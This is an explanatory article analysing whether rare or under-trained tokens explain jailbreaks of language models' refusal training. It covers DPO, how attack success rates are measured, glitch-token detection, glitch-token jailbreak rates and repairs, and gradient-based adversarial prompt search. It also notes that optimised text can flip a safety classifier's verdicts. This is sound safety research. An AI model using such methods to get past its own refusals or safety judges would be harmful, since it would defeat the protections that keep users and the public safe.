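# Why rare token sequences can evade a language model's safety training

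## Tokens, embeddings and refusal training

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies that build chat assistants from these models add a later stage, called safety training, that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, among other things. But researchers have found sequences of characters, many of them gibberish to people, that make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. One explanation is that these sequences fall in regions of the model's embedding space (the space of vectors in which it represents its input) that training barely covered. Whether this is right depends on how text enters a model, how developers train refusal, and what researchers count as a successful attack.

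### From text to the first answer token

A model works on tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a symbol or some bytes. Many vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, a compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to text. The procedure starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair of symbols in a training text into a new symbol, for as many merges as the designer chooses. In the paper's toy example, the text contains "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", and after four merges the vocabulary includes "low" and a word-final "er". The tokenizer can then split "lower" into "low" and "er", even though that word never occurs in the text. Because the merges apply in a set order, every string has one standard split, called its canonical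 tokenization. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) sets out this property formally.

Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, is well behind the current frontier, but it is a convenient example because Meta documented it in unusual detail. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025). Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives an average of 3.94 characters of English per token, so the question "What is France's capital?" is about six tokens long.

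For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a learned vector that is the same wherever the token appears. This vector has 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 16,384 in the largest version. Training shapes a token's embedding mainly through the passages that contain the token. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, 32 in the 8-billion-parameter version and 126 in the largest. At each position, a layer computes a new vector from the current vector and those at earlier positions. This new vector is called the hidden state, and unlike the embedding, it depends on context. For example, the hidden state at "capital" can encode that the question is about France. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It turns these scores into probabilities, picks a token,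 appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A chat model receives the user's message wrapped in chat-template tokens. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the order for Llama 3: a marker that opens the text, a header that names the user as speaker, the message, a marker that ends the turn, and a header that names the assistant. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* tells developers to reproduce this format exactly. Users of an ordinary chat service cannot edit the template tokens, so an attacker there controls only the message between them, as *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) points out. Because the prompt ends with template tokens, the model computes the first token of its answer at a template position, and the user's words affect that token only through the information that the model's layers carry to that position.

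Models that refuse a request usually do so in the first few words of the reply. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins its reply with harmful text continues producing it without further adversarial help. Researchers have also described a "refusal direction" in hidden-state space, along which refused and answered requests differ.

### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining, the long first stage, trains the model to predict the next token across a large body of text. For Llama 3, this was 15 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face. Nothing in that objective favours refusal, so developers usually add it afterwards with two methods.

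Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on requests paired with the answers the developer wants. For a harmful request, that answer is a refusal. Llama 3's version computes the loss only on the answer's tokens and uses the prompt as context.

Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the form that Meta used for Llama 3, known as DPO. It minimises

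$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w)-s(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad s(y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* the preferred answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one. *p*<sub>new</sub> is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and *p*<sub>old</sub> is the probability that a frozen reference copy gives it, so *s*(*y*) measures how far training has raised or lowered the answer's probability. The reference is normally the model as it was after SFT. The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the method holds the model to the reference (Meta set it to 0.1). Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is large when the model orders the pair wrongly and shrinks as the model learns the correct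 order.

The average in this formula runs over a fixed dataset, 𝒟. The loss does not directly constrain the model's behaviour on prompts outside 𝒟, which depends on how the training generalises. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) identify the basic weakness as training safety on a finite set of examples when the space of possible inputs is effectively unbounded.

The sets can be small. For its DPO baseline, *QA-LIGN* (2025) used 1,600 harmful prompts, with the answer of a safety-tuned Llama model as the preferred one and the answer of an "uncensored" variant as the rejected one. A full post-training recipe is much larger, but safety takes up only part of it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the recipe of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2. It has 866,138 rows of SFT data and 378,301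 preference pairs, and just 14,534 of those pairs, just under 4 percent, reuse a safety prompt from the SFT stage word for word. (That is an exact-match count, so paraphrased safety prompts would escape it.)

Safety training needs more than examples of refusal, because a model that refuses everything is useless. To limit over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, Meta's team also collected "borderline" prompts, which resemble harmful ones but deserve an answer. One example is a request for ways to steal the spotlight from a friend who always acts like the main character. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports a subtler version of the problem. The designers of its safety data added short harmless requests beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain", because otherwise the data would have paired short task requests almost entirely with refusals. A model trained on such data could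 learn to refuse short requests instead of harmful ones and still score nearly as well on the training examples. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, and they may give different results on inputs outside that set.

### When an attack counts as a success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack yields a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. Results can vary widely under this definition.

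Some studies average over all attempts, while others count a request as broken if any one of *K* attempts succeeds. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) identifies this difference as a cause of unfair comparisons. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that a 1 percent chance on one attempt becomes about 60 percent over 90 attempts, with no improvement in the attack. Automated searches adapt as they go, so their attempts are not independent, but the same caution applies to comparing a string found by search with a single handwritten prompt.

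The choice of judge matters at least as much. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues scored an output as toxic if it contained a chosen word. Other early studies used keyword filters, which CASCADE describes as frequently wrong. This is a particular worry for strange inputs, because a filter that only checks for the absence of refusal phrases would count rambling as a successful attack. More recent work mostly uses a second language model as judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked several of these judges against human majority votes on 596 answers. Three general chat models identified between 6 and 65 percent of the answers that people had labelled harmful, while a purpose-built classifier identified 97 percent but also flagged some harmless ones. The same set of answers can therefore produce a low or a high success rate, depending on the judge. An automated search for adversarial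 text, run against the classifier's open weights, reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts. The sample is small, but it suggests that refusal is not the only behaviour vulnerable to optimised strings.

Using one judge throughout does not fully solve the problem, because a judge may err more on one model's answers than on another's. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two equally vulnerable systems have measured rates of 46 and 60 percent. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports each success rate beside the rate of unsafe answers to the unmodified prompts. This baseline is useful because a model that already answers 20 percent of harmful requests would give some unsafe answers without the attack.

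### Four meanings of "rare region"

The claim that adversarial sequences reach rare regions of embedding space sounds like a single hypothesis. It covers at least four.

The simplest case is a single under-trained token, a vocabulary entry that occurred so seldom in training that training hardly shaped its embedding. Byte-pair encoding can produce such tokens by itself. Sennrich and colleagues mention "safeguar", a piece that the procedure created on the way to "safeguard". Every occurrence of "safeguar" was then merged into the longer piece, so the shorter one stayed in the vocabulary with no examples of its own. They never found such a piece in their test data, though they also kept infrequent pieces out of the network's vocabulary to guard against noise. Some under-trained tokens in modern models are glitch tokens, which cause errors on tasks as simple as repeating a word.

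An input can also be unusual when every token in it is common. Shuffling the words of the question about France produces an odd sequence, and so does splitting a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. With the toy vocabulary above, "lower" could in principle reach the model as "l", "o", "w" and "er". Each token has a well-trained embedding and only the combination is new, so any peculiarity arises in the hidden states, where the layers combine the tokens.

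Some input vectors belong to no token. The embedding table of the small Llama 3 model contains 128,256 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and nearly all of that space lies between them. Typed text can only produce vectors from the table, but someone with access to the model's internals can change the vectors directly. Carlini and colleagues used images instead, which models that accept them convert into continuous vectors that need not match any vocabulary entry. Saglam and Kalogerias moved prompt embeddings so slightly that each remained closest to its original token, and this was enough to steer models towards safer answers. Such a vector never appears in the training data, even when its nearest token is an everyday word, so a vector can be close to a common token and still be new to the model.

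The last meaning is a coverage gap, a set of inputs that the model understands because pretraining included similar material, but that safety training did not include. The standard example is languages other than English. Meta's team found that safety training in English "does not readily transfer to other languages" and that each language needed good safety data of its own. A fluent Hindi sentence consists of trained tokens in a normal order, so nothing about the text is odd. If the model fails to refuse a harmful request in Hindi, researchers call the cause mismatched generalisation, which means that the model's ability to follow requests has extended to more inputs than its tendency to refuse harmful ones.

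Each meaning of "rare" calls for a different fix. Removing dead vocabulary entries would deal with under-trained tokens but not with shuffled words or Hindi. More safety data in Hindi would not help with "safeguar". Evidence that adversarial prompts are rare in one of these senses does not show that they are rare in the others, even if "out of distribution" seems to cover them all.

### Why novelty alone explains little

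Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows 128,256<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>102</sup>, sequences of 20 tokens. Its pretraining text of 15 trillion tokens contains at most about 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> different sequences of that length, or about one in every 10<sup>89</sup> possible sequences. Most three-token sequences are also missing from the text, since there are about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> of them and pretraining can have included at most about 0.7 percent.

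Nearly all of these sequences are nonsense, but the ones a person might write still far outnumber the stretches in the training text. If a writer had only ten reasonable choices at each of 20 positions, there would be 10<sup>20</sup> possible sentences, more than six million times the number of stretches. Ordinary sentences of more than a few words are usually new to the model, and it handles them well. It also refuses many harmful requests in wordings that safety training never contained, since otherwise anyone could avoid refusal by rephrasing a question.

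An adversarial sequence's absence from the training data cannot explain its effect, because almost every harmless input is also absent, as is almost every random string that leaves refusal intact. An early result from a related task supports this. Carlini and colleagues let two automated search methods alter up to 30 tokens to make Vicuna, a model fine-tuned against toxic output, produce a chosen toxic phrase. The methods succeeded in 0 to 8 percent of cases, against as much as 84 percent on GPT-2, which had no such fine-tuning. This didn't prove that Vicuna was robust, since the same paper showed that the methods of the time missed adversarial inputs known to exist, and search has improved since. But these methods try many strange strings, and even a poor search would have succeeded quickly if strangeness were enough.

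The count also means that nearly every possible input is absent from a safety dataset of a few thousand or even a million examples, so absence alone doesn't explain a failure. The coverage-gap explanation also needs an independent account of which differences from the training examples affect the model's behavior. Without one, any failure can be called a gap after the fact.

The evidence has to show whether rarity, in any of the four senses, is necessary for these failures, sufficient for them, or a by-product of how researchers find such prompts. If it is necessary, readable prompts made of common tokens in a normal order should not defeat refusal. If it is sufficient, randomly chosen rare tokens or scrambled text should defeat refusal regularly. Rarity could be a by-product because a search over the whole vocabulary, with no preference for readable text, will tend to return something odd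 whether or not the oddity helps defeat refusal. In that case, random strings as rare as a successful one should mostly fail to defeat refusal, and a search confined to common words should still find prompts that succeed. Rarity could also make these failures more likely without being necessary or sufficient. That is harder to test because it requires comparisons in which rarity varies while the search effort, the request and the judge stay the same.

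## Vocabulary entries that training barely touched

In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that certain vocabulary entries made OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave bizarrely. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a later GPT-3 model answered "Distribute" when asked to repeat it. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) reports that such tokens also made answers vary between runs at temperature zero, where a model always picks its highest-scoring token and should give the same answer every time. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) states that OpenAI patched the worst cases. New cases still turn up, and *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

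The usual explanation is that these strings were in the vocabulary but hardly appeared in the text OpenAI trained the models on. A comparison in *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) supports this. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer, but their developers trained them on other text. SolidGoldMagikarp appears under-trained in those two models but not in the GPT-2 models that Land and Bartolo examined. The string is the same in every case, so the fault must come from the training each model received.

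### How an entry misses its training

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, usually on a smaller collection of text than the model's training data. A string that is frequent in the smaller collection gets a vocabulary entry even if it is nearly absent from the training data.

A mismatch between the text used to build a tokenizer and the text used to train a model can leave many more tokens under-trained. The research group EleutherAI built the GPT-NeoX tokenizer on the Pile, the same dataset it used to train GPT-NeoX 20B, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in that model. Ai2's OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has 178. Alibaba extended an OpenAI tokenizer to more than 150,000 entries for its Qwen1.5 models, and the 32-billion-parameter version has 2,450 confirmed under-trained tokens. The smallest Llama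 2 model, which has a vocabulary of 32,000, has 20.

Sometimes a single document can create a token. The developers of StarCoder2, an open model for code, published the data behind its tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could trace odd entries to their origin. Several long ones came from one file that repeated pseudo-Latin filler text to show how long a Java variable name can be. Others, all Swiss German words, came from a list of Wordle solutions. *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces all but two of a list of unexplained GPT-2 glitch tokens to passages in OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's training data. These tokens therefore probably did appear in training, but rarely.

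Byte-pair encoding itself produces more barely trained entries, because it keeps the intermediate steps towards longer ones, as it did with "safeguar" and "safeguard". GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", a step towards the username "TheNitromeFan". Some tokenizers also have an entry for each of the 256 possible bytes, but 13 of those bytes never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding of text, so no ordinary document can train their entries.

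### What happens to the embedding

Most of the large models that Land and Bartolo studied keep separate tables for the input embeddings and the output vectors, which turn the last hidden state into a score for each token. Each training step computes a gradient, which shows how to change every number in the model to reduce the loss on the current batch of text. If a token is absent from the batch, changing its input embedding would not change the loss, so the gradient for that embedding is zero.

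Many training recipes also use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In the common form, the embedding *v* of one token changes as

$$v_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,v_t - \eta\,u_t$$

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay and *u<sub>t</sub>* is the change that the optimiser derives from current and recent gradients. For a token that never occurs, *u<sub>t</sub>* is always zero, and after *T* steps only the decay is left:

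$$v_T = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\,v_0 \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}\,v_0$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the exponent is −3, so the vector keeps about 5 percent of its original length. It loses half its length roughly every 23,000 steps. Real training recipes lower the learning rate over time, so the sum of the learning rates over all steps replaces η*T*. If a token occurs occasionally, each occurrence changes the vector, and the decay then gradually shrinks that change.

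The vector of an absent token shrinks during training but keeps its random initial direction, which carries no information about the token. Because all these vectors shrink towards the same point, they end up close to one another.

Not every training recipe has this effect. The first OLMo model was trained without weight decay, and GPT-NeoX applied decay only to weights used in the current step. In both cases, the embeddings of absent tokens stayed clearly above zero.

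A short vector may still have a strong effect. Models such as Llama normalise each vector before a layer processes it:

$$N(v) = g \odot \frac{v}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(v^2)+\varepsilon}}$$

Here *g* is a learned scale for each coordinate, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. As long as the mean square of *v* is much larger than ε, the length of *v* cancels out, and the first layer receives a vector of normal size that points in an arbitrary direction. Once the mean square falls below ε, the output shrinks with the input. Suppose the coordinates start with a standard deviation of 0.02 and ε is 0.00001, both common choices. Shrinking the vector to 5 percent of its length lowers its mean square from 0.0004 to 0.000001, but the first layer still receives a substantial input, with about 30 percent of the usual length.

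But normalisation affects only the copy of the vector that the layer works on. The layer adds its result to the original vector, and if the original is tiny, the sum is almost entirely the layer's result. From then on, the hidden state at that position mostly reflects the surrounding text and the layer's response to a random direction. This would explain why a model outputs a different word when asked to repeat such a token, though the explanation is an inference from the architecture and not an experimental finding.

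Other models, including GPT-2 and Google's Gemma, have tied embeddings, where one table supplies both the input and output vectors. In these models an absent token's vector changes at every step, because training lowers the score of every token except the correct next one. If the model gives the absent token probability *p* at a position where the final hidden state is *h*, the gradient for its vector is *ph*, and the optimiser moves the vector slightly against *h*. The push weakens as *p* approaches zero. All absent tokens receive nearly the same pushes, so their vectors come to share a direction, away from the average hidden state. Their length no longer identifies them. Their input vectors are no longer arbitrary either, but training has shaped them only to keep the tokens out of the model's output.

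### Detection from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned this reasoning into a search method. In models with separate tables, they rank tokens by the length of the input embedding, shortest first. In models with tied embeddings, they take entries that they know to be unused, average their vectors into a reference *u*, and rank every token by its cosine distance from it:

$$C_i = 1-\frac{v_i\cdot u}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

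This is zero when a token's vector points in exactly the same direction as the reference.

A ranking has no natural cut-off, so the top 2 percent of candidates are tested by experiment. Each candidate is put into highly repetitive prompts that would make a normal token in its place almost certain to come next. If the model gives the candidate a probability below 1 percent in every prompt, the candidate is confirmed as barely trained.

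The ranking works well where it can be checked. OLMo's training data is public, and in OLMo v1.7 the rankings follow how often a token occurred in training across ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompt test on all 49,575 eligible tokens of that model. The test confirmed 191 tokens that the model cannot produce, and 175 of those were among the 993 ranked in the top 2 percent. (Their main table has 178 for the same model.) So a measurement of the weights, made without running the model, finds more than nine in ten of these tokens.

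Confirmed tokens typically make up 0.1 to 1 percent of a vocabulary. This is good evidence that rarity in training damages a token's vector and that the damage affects the model's behaviour, but the evidence is about copying text, not refusal.

### Why the counts differ forty-fold

Other researchers identify problem tokens by the errors they cause rather than by how little training they received. Li and colleagues gave seven models three tasks for each token: repeat it, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and count its characters. They classified a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks, and found 7,895 across the seven models.

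They also found that glitch tokens cluster. In a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings of Llama 2 7B's chat version, most of the glitch tokens lie close together. Projections can exaggerate clusters, but their detection tool, GlitchHunter, works from the original vectors. It links each token to its nearest neighbours, divides the resulting graph into clusters and keeps the clusters in which tests find glitch tokens. It then repeats these steps until nothing changes. Its precision reaches 99.44 percent, so nearly everything it flags is a glitch token. But it finds only 63.20 percent of glitch tokens on average, so more than a third fall outside the clusters it keeps.

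Using the same three tasks, Tang and colleagues label 17.17 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary as glitch tokens, and 11.86 percent for Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model. With a stricter test, Land and Bartolo confirmed 0.43 percent of the vocabulary of Llama 3 8B, which is the same size as Llama 3.1 8B's.

| Model | What counts as a failure | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Probability of the token stays below 1% in repetitive prompts | 556 | 0.43% |
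| Llama 3.1 8B | Fails to repeat the token exactly | 11,733 | 9.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fails to repeat or to spell it | 16,579 | 12.93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | 22,026 | 17.17% |

The models are closely related, so most of the gap must come from the tests. A model that gives the right token a 5 percent probability passes Land and Bartolo's test, but it would normally fail to repeat the token when it has to output its most probable token. Land and Bartolo also tested only 2,540 candidates in this model and, unlike Tang and colleagues, left out tokens that hold just part of a character.

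Spelling and counting are harder still, for a different reason. The model receives each token as a single vector, without its letters, so it can spell the token only if it has learned the spelling from other text. A quarter of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B fail only the counting task. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80 percent of each vocabulary passes this task, so failures must have something to do with the particular token. That is fair, but the property that causes a token to fail need not be its rarity.

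Several details suggest that rarity in the training data often isn't what makes a token a glitch token. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens make up more than 2 percent of all the tokens in three widely used chat datasets, so many of them are not rare. Their examples include "wurden", an everyday German verb form, and "doesn", the first part of "doesn't". They also list a case in which GPT-4 declined to repeat an offensive word, which is a result of safety training, not a damaged embedding. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 share a tokenizer and, according to Li and colleagues, their training data, but the overlap between their glitch tokens is only about 34 percent. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 15,878 glitch tokens, over a quarter fewer than the 8-billion one. If token frequency determined which tokens fail,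 models with the same tokenizer and data should fail on mostly the same ones.

Tokens labeled as glitches do cause failures in more realistic tasks. Tang and colleagues drew 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and tested each token in three tasks: answering a question about something with that name, copying a sentence, and completing a piece of code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7 percent of the tokens. Glitch tokens do much less harm when they merely appear in a text. In 489 cases, a question from a standard benchmark contained a glitch token that the researchers' method could replace, and replacing it changed the outcome in only seven.

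Some later detectors rely less on whether a token's vector is short or oddly placed. *GlitchProber* (2024) trains a simple classifier on features of the model's internal activity. Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors based on embedding patterns can miss other kinds of anomalies, so their *GlitchMiner* searches for tokens that leave the model as uncertain as possible about what comes next. A detector that is better at finding glitch tokens in this broad sense is not necessarily better at finding under-trained ones.

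### One text, two encodings

Two recent papers with overlapping authors give very different figures for how much glitch tokens weaken refusal. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, report that glitch tokens readily bypass safety training, producing unsafe outputs in 96.36 percent of cases on average. Their repair method, GlitchEdit, lowers this to 2.87 percent. The GlitchPatch paper, from October 2026, follows the same general procedure and finds 23.4 percent before repair and 8.8 percent with GlitchEdit. A difference in the choice of tokens, the models, the number of attempts or the judge could explain the gap. The GlitchPatch paper describes its test more fully and makes a better comparison.

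GlitchPatch repairs a glitch token without changing the model or the text, by replacing the token with a sequence of normal tokens that spell the same string. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens, all at once, so that the tokenizer would stop one step earlier. This repaired 36.82 percent of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 40.73 percent in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also broke normal tokens. For example, without "rastructure", a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, the tokenizer can no longer build "Infrastructure", and the model fails on the pieces. The overall share of glitch tokens rose in both models.

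GlitchPatch keeps the merge rules and edits the token sequence they produce. For each glitch token, it lists the ways to write the same string with normal vocabulary entries, tests the most promising ones on repetition, spelling and counting prompts, and stores the best if it also passes a separate set of checks. When the glitch token appears in an input, the system substitutes the stored sequence. If no sequence qualified, the glitch token stays. This repairs 85.10 percent of glitch tokens on average across ten models. The models also predict the text after the token slightly better. Their loss on the next 32 tokens, which are identical in both versions, falls by 3.8 percent on average.

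For the safety test, Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and inserted into each request one glitch token, drawn at random from that model's full list. A language model judged the answers, which were limited to 64 tokens. That length is enough to show whether a model refuses but often too short for a complete harmful answer. On a sample of 100 outputs, the judge agreed with two human annotators 93 percent of the time.

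| Model | Unsafe with the glitch token | Unsafe after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 4.1% |
| Average | 23.4% | 6.1% |

The re-encoding is a useful control because it keeps the characters, their order, the request, the model weights and the judge the same. Unsafe answers still fell by about three-quarters. The string's meaning and odd appearance had not changed, so the way it is encoded must matter. Some of the remaining unsafe answers may come from tokens that GlitchPatch could not replace. It has a replacement for 89.2 percent of glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, so about one request in nine was left unchanged. If those requests produced unsafe answers at the original rate, they would account for 2.4 of the remaining 4.9 points.

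However, Tang and colleagues do not report results for the same requests without any glitch token, so we can't tell how much the tokens raised the rate of unsafe answers. If the plain requests would have produced unsafe answers 5 percent of the time, the glitch tokens more than quadrupled the rate, and re-encoding removed nearly all of the increase. If the plain rate was 20 percent, the tokens added only 3.4 points, and re-encoding lowered the rate well below that of the plain requests, perhaps because the models are more likely to refuse a request that contains an odd string. The test does show that, when the string was in the request, encoding it as a single glitch token led to unsafe answers almost four times as often as spelling it in normal tokens. But GlitchPatch had selected that spelling for good behaviour on other tasks, so the comparison is not with an average replacement.

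The other repair methods in the same test show that repairing more tokens does not always prevent more unsafe answers. GlitchEdit leaves the tokenization alone and blends the glitch token's embedding with those of normal neighbours. It lowers the unsafe rate to 8.8 percent, which independently supports the idea that the vector matters. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) instead adds a small trained branch to the model that switches on when a glitch token appears. It repairs more tokens than GlitchEdit in all three models, but lowers the unsafe rate only to 15.6 percent. GlitchProber, which corrects the model's internal values during processing, repairs the fewest tokens and leaves the rate at 21.2 percent. If unsafe answers came directly from the model's inability to read the token, GlitchCleaner should have prevented more of them than GlitchEdit. Tang and colleagues note that GlitchEdit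 targets unsafe behaviour directly, which may be why it does better here, but this also means that a model able to repeat and spell a token will not necessarily refuse an unsafe request that contains it.

Reported repair rates differ between papers. GlitchCleaner's own paper reports a rate of 86.88 percent for the method, while the GlitchPatch comparison reports 70.73 percent. GlitchProber's own paper reports 50.06 percent, while the same comparison reports 24.63 percent. The papers tested different models, so these differences don't necessarily mean that any of the measurements are wrong.

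Most of the tokens in the safety test were probably not under-trained in the strict sense, which is a bigger problem for the rarity explanation. Land and Bartolo confirmed 462 such tokens in Llama 3 70B. If Llama 3.1 70B has about as many, and all of them are among its 15,878 glitch tokens, they make up 2.9 percent of the list, or about 29 of the 1,000 requests. The model gave 173 unsafe answers, so even if all 29 of those requests succeeded, more than 140 unsafe answers would have come from requests without a severely under-trained token. Land and Bartolo's count is conservative, and under-training is a matter of degree, so milder cases could contribute. But the test cannot distinguish a mildly under-trained token from one that is merely hard to spell. Sorting the requests by the length of the token's embedding, or by its frequency where the training data is public, could separate the two.

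In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues claim that these effects transfer between models, reporting safety failures across model families and tokenizers. This also suggests that neglected embeddings are not the full explanation. A string that is one token in the first model will often be split by another model's tokenizer into several tokens, each with its own training history. If the string still causes harm in the second model, the first model's neglected embedding cannot be the reason.

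Common tokens can also disrupt refusal. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) found that many of the single tokens that produced harmful answers in its tests were very common in training data, and suggests that the contexts in which they usually appear cause the effect. Geiping and colleagues, by contrast, found under-trained tokens without looking for them. Their automated search for adversarial prompts against Llama 2 kept returning a handful of glitch tokens, including "Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files", which Land and Bartolo later confirmed was under-trained by examining the model's weights.

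## How automated search arrives at rare tokens

Geiping and colleagues' search may have returned glitch tokens because these tokens help a search succeed, or because a search over a whole vocabulary picks up rare tokens whether they help or not. Jailbreaks make it hard to tell which explanation is right, because the result also depends on the request, the model's safety training and the judge. But the same kind of search can be used harmlessly, to find a gibberish prompt that makes a model behave as an ordinary prompt would.

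### A gibberish twin for an ordinary prompt

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, start from an ordinary prompt *p*\*, such as "Name two ways to aerate soil." They sample *n* answers to it from the model, *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d<sub>n</sub>*, and measure how far any other prompt *p* is from the original:

$$d_{KL}(p^*\Vert p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i\mid p^*)-\log P(d_i\mid p)\big]$$

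Here *P*(*d* | *p*) is the probability that the model gives answer *d* to prompt *p*. With enough answers, the average approaches the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only if the two are identical. The first term does not depend on *p*, so the search only has to find the prompt that makes the sampled answers most probable. The formula has no term for whether *p* is readable or how common its tokens are.

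For the soil prompt, the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. When GPT-4 was given the same answers and asked for a prompt that could have produced them, it suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" This is much easier to read but has a divergence of 19.4, perhaps because it omits the request for two ways. Across 100 prompts for Vicuna, searches that started from GPT-4's suggestion produced a prompt closer to the original than the suggestion itself in 92 percent of comparisons.

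Many of these "evil twins" also work on other models. The researchers gave the 100 Vicuna twins to Google's Gemini Pro, and GPT-4, used as a judge, gave 75 of the answers the top mark for answering the original prompt. Gemini Pro and Vicuna do not share an embedding table, so these twins can't depend entirely on peculiarities of Vicuna's embeddings.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so testing every replacement for a single token of a prompt would take about 32,000 runs of the model. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a shortcut for a similar problem, finding which letters to change in a news story so that a classifier assigns it to the wrong topic. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a story about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech". The method estimates the effect of every possible change from one run of the classifier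 and one gradient computation.

For tokens, the estimate is

$$\Delta L \approx (v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}})\cdot g$$

where *L* is the loss (here, the divergence), *v*<sub>old</sub> and *v*<sub>new</sub> are the embeddings of the current token and its possible replacement, and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. A negative value predicts an improvement. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, with *v*<sub>old</sub> = (1, 0) and *g* = (0.5, −0.3). A candidate at (0, 2) would give −1.1, a predicted improvement, while one at (0, −2) would give +0.1, slightly worse than no change.

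The estimate extends the slope of the loss at the current token in a straight line, so it can be inaccurate when the new token is far away. *AutoPrompt* (2020) looked for prompts that improve a model's performance on classification tasks. It used the estimate only to draw up a shortlist, then chose between the candidates by running the model on each. *ADAPT* (2026), which looks for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model, treats the estimate's accuracy as a working assumption. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the same formula to alter a model's published reasoning so that it is less useful for training a copy. Zou and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this kind of search in 2023 to produce adversarial suffixes, as *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) recounts.

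### What the twins are made of

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, searched for twins on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and on a small model they trained on simple children's stories. The stories model has one token per word, so its prompts contain no word fragments. After discarding poor matches, they had 2,043 twins for the stories model and between 532 and 1,156 for each of the others.

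To see which tokens matter, they removed each one in turn and measured the change in the model's behaviour:

$$s_i=d_{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p_{-i})$$

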